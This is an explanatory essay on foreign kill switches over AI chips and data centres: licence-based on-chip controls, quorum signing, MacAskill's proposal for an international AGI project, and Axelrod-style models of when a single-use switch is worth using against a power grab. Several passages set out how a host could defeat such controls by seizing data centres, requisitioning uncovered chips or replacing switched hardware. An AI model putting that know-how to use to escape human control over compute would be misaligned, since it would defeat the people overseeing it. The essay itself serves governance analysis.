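# Can a Foreign Kill Switch over AI Compute Be Used Only Once, and What Could It Still Deter?

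## What is a foreign kill switch over AI compute, and who would hold it?

A foreign kill switch over AI compute is any means by which a state or group of states can stop the computers that another country uses to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. AI compute means the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the data centres that house them. The host is the state where the compute is located, and the holder is the foreign state or group of states that can stop it. Researchers have proposed such switches for arms control and for enforcing safety rules. Some also hope that a switch could prevent a power grab, which is an attempt by a person or small group to take or keep state power unlawfully. A self-coup is a power grab by a leader already in office who removes the limits on that office.

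People who seize a state have always needed soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to help. Some coups have failed because they refused. AI systems able to do the same work would weaken that check, and a leader who relied on those systems would depend on the computers that run them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain for AI chips with the nuclear one. Only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would take tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses. A site that size could not be hidden or moved quickly. However, controlling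 compute would be less effective if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training over many sites, Belfield notes. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a switch meant to stop a power grab would have to reach smaller data centres too.

### How a holder could stop the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a remote off-switch works reliably only if the chip needs an unexpired licence to run, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop command sent over the network. The licence is a short message signed with a cryptographic key that only the switch's holder possesses, and the holder stops the chip by not sending the next one.

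Engineers have outlined several ways to build such a switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes one that would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry, which would fail when the block's usage allowance ran out. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance if its licence expired.

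Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The designers keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The chip is instead controlled remotely through rules loaded onto the guarantee processor, and the power to write those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

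A quorum is the number of holders who must agree before the compute may run or be stopped. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic arrangement in which a few major states or blocs act as approvers. All of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a device without a valid version locks down or falls back to a small set of permitted computations. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

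The size of that fraction determines who holds a switch over whom. Suppose nine states can sign and a chip needs *k* signatures to keep running. Then 10 − *k* refusals stop it. If *k* is nine, any single state can shut down everyone's chips. If *k* is six, it takes four states. If *k* is one, all nine must refuse, so a host that is one of the signers can renew its own chips indefinitely, and the others have no switch over it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a high requirement lets a minority hold the whole system hostage, though they note that some would welcome this as leverage for weaker states. They also discuss a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' compute. They expect states to bargain with this veto often but rarely use it.

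A legal cut-off needs no special hardware. A government orders a company under its jurisdiction to suspend a foreign customer's accounts, or to stop selling chips and spare parts. The June 2026 cut-off of US AI models was a legal cut-off. The reach of such an order depends on who owns the machines. An order to a cloud company stops the customers who rent from it, but does not affect a data centre that the host country's own firms own and operate. An export ban does not stop chips that have already been delivered from running.

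### What exists and what is only a design

Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness. "Requires R&D" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear path to building it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies deny access to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
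| Checks on where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | Speculative |

So the existing switches are legal and commercial, and switches inside the chip are still only designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take four more years to spread widely. On those figures, a programme begun today would take five and a half to eight years to cover most of the world's AI chips. Political acceptability matters as much as timing. Ansari expects many states to find a single authority with the power to disable their chips unacceptable, and finds that nobody has worked out in detail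 how to divide that power among several authorities.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes the idea, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". American law does not require a kill switch either. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would make exporters verify where their chips are. It cleared a House committee in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill and that the final text was due in December. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, maintains in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches, but the clause the non-profit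 quotes only bars reading the act as requiring one. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes provisions that would also have the Department of Commerce assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

Location tracking is already in use. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, which can indicate what country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool to prove where their GPUs are, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Tracking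 a chip does not stop it, but it is a short step from one to the other. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that drop into a restricted mode unless a trusted server confirms their location. Whoever runs the server could then shut down a particular chip by withholding that confirmation.

### MacAskill's proposal

The most concrete plan for giving America's allies a switch over compute in America comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published it. MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They would do so through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, through which states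 jointly ran communications satellites. He calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would get 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and other countries and investors the rest, though companies would get no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds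 of the founders.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. All of them would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could access. MacAskill says the switches guard against defection by the United States, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". He wants a physical safeguard because eight allies with 15 per cent of the votes cannot outvote a majority partner, and no vote can stop a government that has sent troops into the data centres. The allies could unplug the half of the compute on their own soil, but without a switch they would have no way to shut down the American half.

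The second safeguard concerns model weights, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy can run the system on other chips, so stopping one set of data centres achieves little if the weights have already left. MacAskill would encrypt them and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that two thirds must agree. He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To apply it to nine members with a threshold of six, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five,

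p(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

in which s is the secret key and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime number. Each member receives one point on the curve. Any six points fix the whole curve and so reveal s. Five points are compatible with every possible value of s and reveal nothing. The United States would therefore need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four members could keep them locked. The protection covers stored weights. A model in use has to be readable by the chips that run it, and someone who seizes a working data centre may be able to copy it from there, unless the chips are themselves built to prevent that.

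MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use the switch alone or several would have to agree, or whether the chips could be restarted afterwards. His draft treaty, in an appendix, contains no article on kill switches or split weights, but it lists enforcement among the major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. If using the switch counted as enforcement, the United States could veto it with its 52 per cent of the votes. The switch restrains Washington only if the allies can use it without a vote.

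He also doubts that the United States would accept it. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, offers a milder variant and credits it to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the project's GPUs and could destroy its own at any time if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. This threat is weaker because no foreign leader could destroy American-owned chips. Allies could deny a defecting United States only their own share of the compute. Each member's switch would work only once, whatever the host did next, because the member would have no chips left to destroy, although eight allies would still have eight separate switches.

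Defection by the United States and a power grab inside it are different events. The government could break the treaty with the full support of its courts and legislature, and a president could carry out a self-coup while keeping every promise to the allies. MacAskill connects the two because one of his aims is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. But the trigger he describes is the seizure of data centres, so a holder who wanted to deter self-coups would need a broader trigger.

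### Two directions of control

In MacAskill's plan, allies would hold a kill switch over compute in the United States. Today, the United States has nearly all the existing control, and it applies to compute abroad. Washington writes the export controls, American companies design most of the chips and own the largest clouds, and the customers who must now prove where their GPUs are located are outside the United States. The allies' nearest equivalent, MacAskill notes, is that the chip-supply countries could threaten to withhold GPUs or the Dutch lithography machines that chip factories depend on. Withholding them would slow the growth of American compute but leave installed chips running, so it would be a poor response to a coup that lasts a week.

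The direction also affects how easily a host could escape. A small country that loses access to American chips has few alternatives. Aarne and Petrie concede that a host that can make its own chips can leave gradually by returning to chips without the controls, but they add that no state yet has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips at home. Evidence about American cut-offs of other countries therefore applies to an allied switch over America only by analogy.

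### The single-use claim

The public record shows no case of anyone using a foreign kill switch over AI compute to stop a power grab. Arguments about what would follow rest on theory and on cut-offs of other things. The most common doubt, the single-use claim, is that using the switch once destroys the holder's ability to use it again. Six premises must hold for this to weaken deterrence as well.

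1. The switch depends on the host's cooperation. The host has the machines in its possession, and the switch lasts only while the host leaves the licence check, the treaty or the foreign supplier in place.
2. Throwing the switch ends that cooperation. Whoever governs the host afterwards, usurper or lawful successor, has learnt that foreigners are willing to stop its compute.
3. The host can then seize the data centres, disable the controls or rebuild with chips that no foreigner can stop, and can do so before the holder needs the switch again. Survival after use, the chance that the switch still works next year if the holder uses it now, is therefore low.
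4. A switch left alone lasts. Persistence, the chance that it still works next year if the holder does not use it now, is high.
5. An unused switch therefore has reserve value, meaning what the holder expects to gain later from still having it. The holder gives this up by acting, and so acts only above a threshold, the lowest stakes at which it would throw the switch.
6. The host can estimate the threshold. Below it the holder has no credible threat, that is, no threat that the host believes the holder would carry out, and someone planning a power grab can try to keep each step small enough to stay there.

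## Why might the switch work only once?

Suppose a president suspends the legislature, and the foreign holders of a chip-based switch respond by refusing to renew the licences on the country's AI chips. One can only infer what would happen next from how such chips would work and how fast companies buy chips and build data centres.

The compute might not stop at once, because a chip keeps running until its licence expires. With the three-month expiry in Aarne and Petrie's arrangement, a usurper could go on computing normally for up to three months after the holders decided to use the switch. To interrupt a coup that lasts a week, holders would need licences that last hours or days. A cloud company can suspend an account much faster once it receives a legal order.

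The host would then look for the cause, and would find it quickly if the switch was public knowledge. A holder could disguise the stop as an accident to keep the option of using the switch again. But a switch can deter only a host that knows about it, so a holder who wants to deter has to do without the disguise. Once the host finds the cause, the holder loses its trust, because officials in the host country can no longer believe that the holder would never act.

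Next, the host would send police or soldiers to seize the data centres, including the buildings, power supply, cooling and chips. Seizure undoes a legal cut-off much more easily than a well-made switch in the hardware. If the holder's only switch was an order to a cloud company, the machines have no lock, and the host can use them again as soon as it finds people who can run them. If the switch is inside the chips, they stay off because the holder still has the signing key. Ansari thinks that a state with specialised semiconductor laboratories could defeat the protections on individual chips, but that repeating the work on thousands of them would be implausibly expensive. A design flaw common to every chip would help the host far more.

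The seizure also ends the legal consent and technical access that the holder relies on. The host repeals the law or leaves the treaty that allowed the switch, sends foreign inspectors home and stops answering location checks. It then stops buying from the holder and replaces the disabled chips with ones that can't be shut down from abroad, which leaves the holder with nothing to switch off.

### How long the host would be without compute

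The quickest way to recover from a shutdown is to take chips that the switch does not cover. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that AI chips with the combined computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of that power. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and the work of cloud customers. A government could requisition such chips and move its own AI systems onto them if it had a usable copy of the model weights. MacAskill's plan for Forethought would leave this route open because it puts switches only in the international project's own data centres.

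If the switch covered every chip in the country, the host would need new ones, but it would still have the buildings and the power. New chips can be installed quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to bring new hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Chipmakers also sold an average of more than a million H100-equivalents a month in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the total sold worldwide tripled that year to about 20 million. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, one of the largest sites, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its computing power equals less than three weeks of global sales at the average 2025 pace.

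Replacing a whole country's chips would take longer, and the growth rate gives a rough estimate. If a host's stock doubles every nine months, the host buys as much in nine months as it already has. A host that lost every chip but kept its buildings and its usual place in the queue for new chips would therefore regain its original stock in about nine months, plus the time to install the last delivery. Part of its compute would return within weeks. A host that chip suppliers refused to serve could wait for years.

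The delay is also much longer if the buildings are gone. Construction times in Epoch's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation. A host with half-finished buildings could need less time. When Epoch AI has no other evidence, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to the first computing, to fit out the interior and connect the machines.

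Electricity supply would limit some hosts. Thirty gigawatts, enough for about 27 sites the size of New Carlisle, would be around 25 per cent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 per cent in France and 90 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States and China could supply it more easily.

These times are too long for new chips to be much help to a usurper who needs AI systems this week to replace unwilling soldiers and officials. But the single-use claim is about the second time the holder needs the switch, and the times are short compared with the life of a treaty.

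### What share the holder would still control

Suppose that the first stop was temporary and the host has its old chips back. A year later the holder wants to stop them again. Assume that the switch once covered all the host's compute, that the old chips still carry it, and that every chip bought since then does not. If the stock doubles every *N* months, the share that the holder can still stop after *t* months is

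share = 2^(−*t*/*N*).

Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. That figure describes the chips sold each quarter, not the installed stock, but the stock eventually grows at the same rate if sales keep growing steadily. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more direct figure of 2.6 times growth in a year, which is close to a nine-month doubling. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 3.3 times growth a year since 2022 implies a doubling every seven months. The last row of the table shows a slower case for comparison.

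| Stock doubles every | Holder's share after one year | Holder's share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 9% |
| 9 months | 40% | 16% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% |

If the host's compute doubles every nine months, it will have two and a half times its original compute after one year. A second stop that shut down 40 per cent of this would still leave the host running one and a half times as much as it had before the first stop. If the second stop came after two years, the host would keep more than five times as much.

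Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. Epoch's measure of the capacity to run agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6 times in a year. By that measure, the old chips would make up only 22 per cent of the total after a year. Egan (2025) also estimates, in *Global Compute and National Security*, that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. A host that wanted only to retrain models as capable as its earlier ones would need about a third of the original compute a year later.

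The calculation supports the single-use claim if the host buys chips without switches only because the holder has used the switch. But the formula applies whether or not the holder has acted. If new chips come without switches anyway, the holder's share still falls to 40 per cent in a year. Persistence is then low, and a holder who saves the switch for a worse emergency will have lost most of it by then. The argument for reserve value assumes that the host will keep installing switches as long as nobody uses them. The host may have its own reasons to stop, and when to use the switch depends on how likely that is.

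### Pauses, throttles and destruction

A stop can be temporary, with the same chips running again afterwards. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat reversibility as one of the things any halt must be designed for. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work. They also judge that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as the systems run only in data centres.

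For a lawful government, removing the switch after a short pause could cost far more than the pause did. Spread over five years, the price of New Carlisle is about $19 million a day, so a week's pause wastes roughly $134 million of investment. It would take about 260 such weeks for the waste to equal the price of rebuilding the site. This estimate excludes the harm to everyone who relied on the computers, which could be many times greater, but it shows why a government might complain about a pause and still keep the machines.

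A usurper would weigh this differently, because one week may decide whether they become president or go to prison. They would do almost anything to get the compute back, but if the pause is short, they may only have to wait. A pause long enough to defeat a coup is also long enough for the host to begin replacing its chips. When the pause ends, the host has all its compute again and knows what the holder is prepared to do.

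A throttle leaves some computing power available. The scheme that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance would leave New Carlisle with the equivalent of 7,000 H100s, far too few to train a leading model but perhaps enough to run an existing one for a small group of officials. A holder could instead slow only the chips that the usurper's ministries use. Companies already have controls this narrow for their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes tools that let an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. Sparing hospitals and businesses would give the public less reason to want the switch removed. But a foreign holder would have to know who was using which chips, and a host that had seized the data centres would be unlikely to tell it.

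Permanent destruction keeps the host without compute for the longest time. A chip is unusable once it has blown its own fuses or been hit by a missile. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes broke structures and cut power, and fighting the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September, it gave up on one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

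This was war damage to general cloud services, so it is evidence about how long destruction lasts, not about how a host reacts to a switch. A company that can move its customers elsewhere also has less reason to hurry than a government that has lost its own compute. But the Emirates' response fits the single-use claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, they were considering underground data centres, which would be harder to hit in a second attack.

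Destroying the chips also leaves the holder with nothing to offer. After only pausing them, the holder can promise to restart them if the usurper steps down, and the usurper's own supporters may want to accept. Once the chips are destroyed, the host has no reason to bargain and a strong incentive to build compute that the holder cannot disable.

### When the switch could work again

Holders who control the supply of replacement chips can slow the fall of the share in the table. If every new chip the host can buy carries the switch, the share does not fall at all. Partial control also helps. With the nine-month doubling, if the holders can block three quarters of the host's purchases, the host adds 0.38 times its original stock in a year instead of 1.52 times. The holders can then still stop 1/1.38 of the total, or 72 per cent, after one year and 43 per cent after two.

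If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that so few companies can make advanced chips that control over their supply is possible in principle, and that most of these companies are in countries traditionally allied with the United States. That control would help the United States against a small host. It would help the allies in MacAskill's plan less against the United States, because Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not one of the founders. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, those already in chip factories would keep working. The suppliers would also be turning away their main customer, as Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Export controls on chips and rare earths give some evidence of how long control over a supply lasts once a state has used it.

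The host may also have agreed beforehand to the grounds on which the holder could act. The host would learn nothing new about the holder from a stop on those grounds, so it should lose less trust than if the holder had decided on the stop alone. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty against superintelligence gives an example of such grounds. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires monitoring of runs above 10²², and covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

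Inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, but they have no comparable way to check whether an emergency decree is lawful. The courts would normally decide that, and a usurper may already control them. A treaty could name events that are easier to observe, such as a cancelled election or soldiers keeping legislators out of their chamber, but a careful usurper would avoid those. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could also block an inspection of its own sites, because the two countries would at first make up the executive council, which would decide by unanimous consent.

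A usurper can abandon a treaty whatever its terms. Prior consent matters more if the shutdown succeeds and a lawful government returns. That government and a surviving usurper have different interests, which the single-use claim doesn't account for. The restored government may owe its position partly to the switch, and may want to keep it in case someone tries again.

A restored government's gratitude might not last, however. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. In July 2025, Egan found even close allies of the United States calling for non-American compute in response to Washington's growing use of economic pressure, though nobody had switched off their chips. That government would have the same worry after foreigners had actually shut down its computers, and it would have to explain to voters why foreigners should still be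 able to do so.

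## When does it pay to use something that works once?

A holder that expects to lose its switch by using it must decide whether an emergency is bad enough to justify using it. Intelligence services have long faced the same choice. In the Second World War, Britain could read German ciphers, but acting on what it read might have given the secret away. The writer Anthony Cave Brown argued that Britain let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to protect the secret, but the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this.

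Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) cites that dispute and builds a general model of when to risk such a resource. Its examples include double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. It also describes a dice game in which the player can act only once. The best rule is to act on the first roll of three or more, which earns $8.25 on average. Acting on the first roll regardless of the number earns $7, and waiting for a six loses $3.

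These figures fit a game in which a player who acts wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, and a player who lets a roll pass loses the number rolled. Someone who waits for a three or more wins $9 on average, but first loses an average of 75 cents on ones and twos. Someone who waits for a six wins $12, but first lets an average of five rolls pass, losing an average of $3 on each.

### The formula

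In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to cyber weapons, which often stop working once the target notices the attack and repairs the flaw behind it. The same mathematics fits any resource that its owner may lose by using it. For a kill switch, the quantities are:

- *s*, the stakes: what the holder would gain by throwing the switch this year. The holder knows this year's stakes, but only the odds of future ones.
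- *T*, the threshold for acting.
- *G*(*T*), the average gain when the holder does act, which is the mean of all stakes at or above *T*.
- *w*, the discount: what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- *P*, persistence: the yearly chance that an unused switch keeps working.
- *S*, survival after use: the same chance for a switch that the holder has just used. Axelrod and Iliev call this "stealth".

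The stakes are how much the switch can achieve, which may be much less than what the emergency threatens. In Axelrod's example, a resource for surprising an enemy's tanks has low stakes in an air battle. Similarly, a coup by soldiers who don't use AI has low stakes for a compute switch, however terrible the coup is, because shutting down the chips would not stop them.

Let *V* be the value of having a working switch at the start of a year, and Pr(s ≥ T) the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold. If they do, the holder gains G(T) on average and may still have a switch next year, which adds wSV. If they do not, the holder waits, and its prospects are worth wPV. So

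V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

Collecting the terms in V on one side gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

The holder picks the threshold that makes V largest. There is also a simple way to check the answer. Acting now yields s + wSV and waiting yields wPV, so the holder should act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is what the holder gives up by using the switch. If the switch never survives use, S is zero and the holder gives up wPV, the entire reserve value. If using the switch doesn't affect its survival, P equals S, so the holder gives up nothing and should act whenever it would gain anything.

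Axelrod and Iliev's examples fall between these extremes. In them, each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. When use halves the chance of survival, raising persistence from 0.1 to 1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 4. When persistence is fixed at 0.8, raising survival after use from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and almost triples the value of the resource.

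### A switch that never survives use

The single-use claim, in its strongest form, sets S at zero. The formula then becomes

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP × (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))].

Axelrod and Iliev think that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, and they represent this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, again equally likely. If persistence is 0.8, a holder with a threshold of 16 acts in two years out of six and gains (16 + 32)/2 = 24 on average. The numerator is 24/3 = 8 and the denominator is 1 − 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.52, so V is 15.4. A threshold of 32 gives 5.33/0.40 = 13.3, and a threshold of 8 gives 9.33/0.64 = 14.6, so 16 is best. This passes the check, because by acting the holder gives up an expected 0.72 × 15.4 = 11.1, which is between 8 and 16.

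| Threshold | Chance of acting each year | Average gain | V if P = 1 | V if P = 0.8 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/6 | 32 | 21.3 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 2/6 | 24 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 3/6 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 15 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The best threshold is 32 if an unused switch lasts for ever, 16 if it has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another year, and 8 if it has a 50 per cent chance.

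If the stakes run from 1 to 6 instead, the best thresholds are 5, 3 and 2. At a persistence of 0.8, for example, a threshold of 3 gives 3/0.76 = 3.95, just ahead of 3.91 for a threshold of 4, and the holder acts in two years out of three. With the skewed stakes and the same persistence, it acts in only one year out of three, because it is worth waiting for an occasional 32 but hardly worth passing up a 4 for a 6. The doubt about kill switches is therefore well founded, since a holder with a durable single-use switch should let lesser power grabs pass if a few would be far worse than the rest.

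But the switch may stop working while the holder waits. At a persistence of 0.8, a holder with a threshold of 32 has only an even chance of ever using it. Nobody knows the persistence of a switch that does not exist yet, but the table suggests that a holder could choose a good threshold without knowing it, because a threshold of 16 is within about 6 per cent of the best value in all three columns.

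### When emergencies are rare

The table assumes an occasion to use the switch every year. Attempts to seize unlawful power in a stable democracy are much rarer. If an emergency comes in one year out of ten, with the same six stakes equally likely when it does and zero stakes otherwise, the best thresholds fall sharply.

| Persistence | Stakes 1 to 32, every year | Stakes 1 to 6, every year | Stakes 1 to 32, one year in ten |
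|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

A holder who passes up a moderately serious power grab may wait decades for a worse one, and the switch may be gone by then. Even a perfectly durable switch is worth using at 8, because the model discounts a gain ten years away to about a third of its value. A holder who didn't discount the future and whose switch could never fail would wait for 32.

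In a note, Axelrod credits William R. Harris with a related point. If the danger to a resource builds up with each year rather than with each event, a country that expects a long peace has reason to use the resource on smaller matters. Rare emergencies therefore favour using the switch sooner, while skewed stakes favour waiting only when the holder can expect the larger stakes to arise while the switch still works.

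### Using a switch before it disappears

A holder that is about to lose its switch gains little by saving it. If it learns that the host will remove the switch next year, persistence drops to zero, and using the switch now gives up no later use. It should then use the switch whenever the stakes justify the direct harm of doing so.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Axelrod and Iliev explain that the attackers had reason to use it soon, because it relied on four software flaws that nobody had yet repaired, and a fix to any of them might have weakened it. The worm's disguise, which kept it undetected for 17 months, gave it good odds of still working after its first use. Axelrod and Iliev also expect a growing market in newly found flaws to make governments use their cyber weapons sooner, since rivals become more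 likely to find the same flaws. By contrast, they think China acted too early when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, because its power to do so would have lasted for years.

A host's investment in chips without switches would have the same effect as the market in flaws. If the benefit of a stop is proportional to the share of compute stopped, and the share a holder can stop falls to 40 per cent in a year, that is equivalent to a persistence of 0.4. With emergencies every year, the best threshold is then 8, and 4 is almost as good. Persistence would be lower if stopping 40 per cent of the compute achieved much less than 40 per cent of the benefit, which might happen if a usurper could run everything they needed on the rest.

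A holder also has reason to use the switch sooner if other holders might use it first. Suppose eight allies share a switch, any one of them can use it, and the host would then remove it for all of them. If each ally has a 5 per cent chance a year of using it for reasons of its own, then any one of them faces a persistence of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, even if the host leaves the switch in place until someone uses it. With yearly emergencies, that lowers the ally's best threshold from 32 to 16.

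This pressure could make a false alarm more likely. A host might buy unrestricted chips because they are cheaper, but the holder would see its coverage shrink and have a reason to act on weaker evidence of a coup than it would otherwise accept.

A switch can also gain value over time. *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020) finds that an attacker saves cyber weapons when they will be worth more later or would cost more to make later. A switch built into chips would gain value as those chips spread, so a holder who used it in the first year would give it up just before it covered far more of the host's compute.

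### Losses that last

Axelrod and Iliev's formula has no separate term for the costs of acting. Paulson and Griffin object to this in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They also consider the idea of stakes too vague to measure, arguing that in a polarised political environment "every situation is considered to be high stakes". They also want future stakes to depend on current ones.

Their alternative drops the threshold and asks for the best date, τ, on which to act. If G(t) is the gain at time t and L(t) is the loss, which is a negative number, the value of acting at τ is

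V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + Σ w^t × [S^(t−τ) × G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ)) × L(t)],

where the sum runs over all later years and uses expected values for future gains and losses. The first term is the immediate gain, reduced by the discount and by the chance that the resource fails before τ. In each later year the resource either still works and brings a further gain, or has failed and brings a loss. Paulson and Griffin have in mind harm such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany after the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

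They prove that the holder should act at once or never when gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily. Suppose the switch never survives use, and using it causes a constant yearly loss that starts next year and is discounted by a factor of 0.9 each year. The total loss is then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or nine times the yearly loss. The holder should use the switch immediately if the gain is larger than that and otherwise never use it, because no better occasion is coming.

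Axelrod and Iliev's model can include these losses. Suppose a holder that uses the switch loses 1 a year for ever through reduced trade and strained alliances. Each of the six stakes is then worth 9 less, so only 16 and 32 are worth acting on, even for a holder that will lose the switch tomorrow. With a persistence of 0.5, the best threshold rises to 16, from 8 if emergencies come every year and from 1 if they come one year in ten. The lasting damage from using the switch may therefore deter a holder more than the loss of the switch does, and it would deter the holder even if the switch could work repeatedly.

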